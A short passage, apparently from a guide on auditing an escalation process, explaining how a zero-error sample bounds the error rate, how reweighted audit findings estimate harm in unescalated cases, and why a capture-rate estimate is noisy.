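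Finding no errors in a sample of 200 routine cases is still consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%, or 1,350 misses, so this plan makes sense only if routine errors do little harm. The team should move some of the audit to routine cases if complaints or sales figures suggest otherwise.

The audit also lets a team estimate the harm in unescalated cases, which it needs to calculate the capture rate. If the one high-stakes miss found in the audit would have cost $50,000, reweighting puts that harm at about $307,000. With $90,000 in the escalated cases, the estimated capture rate is 23%. The true rate is 15% if all ten misses would cost $50,000 each. Finding a second miss of the same size would have lowered the estimate to 13%, so a team should combine several months of audits before changing a rule because of a small difference.
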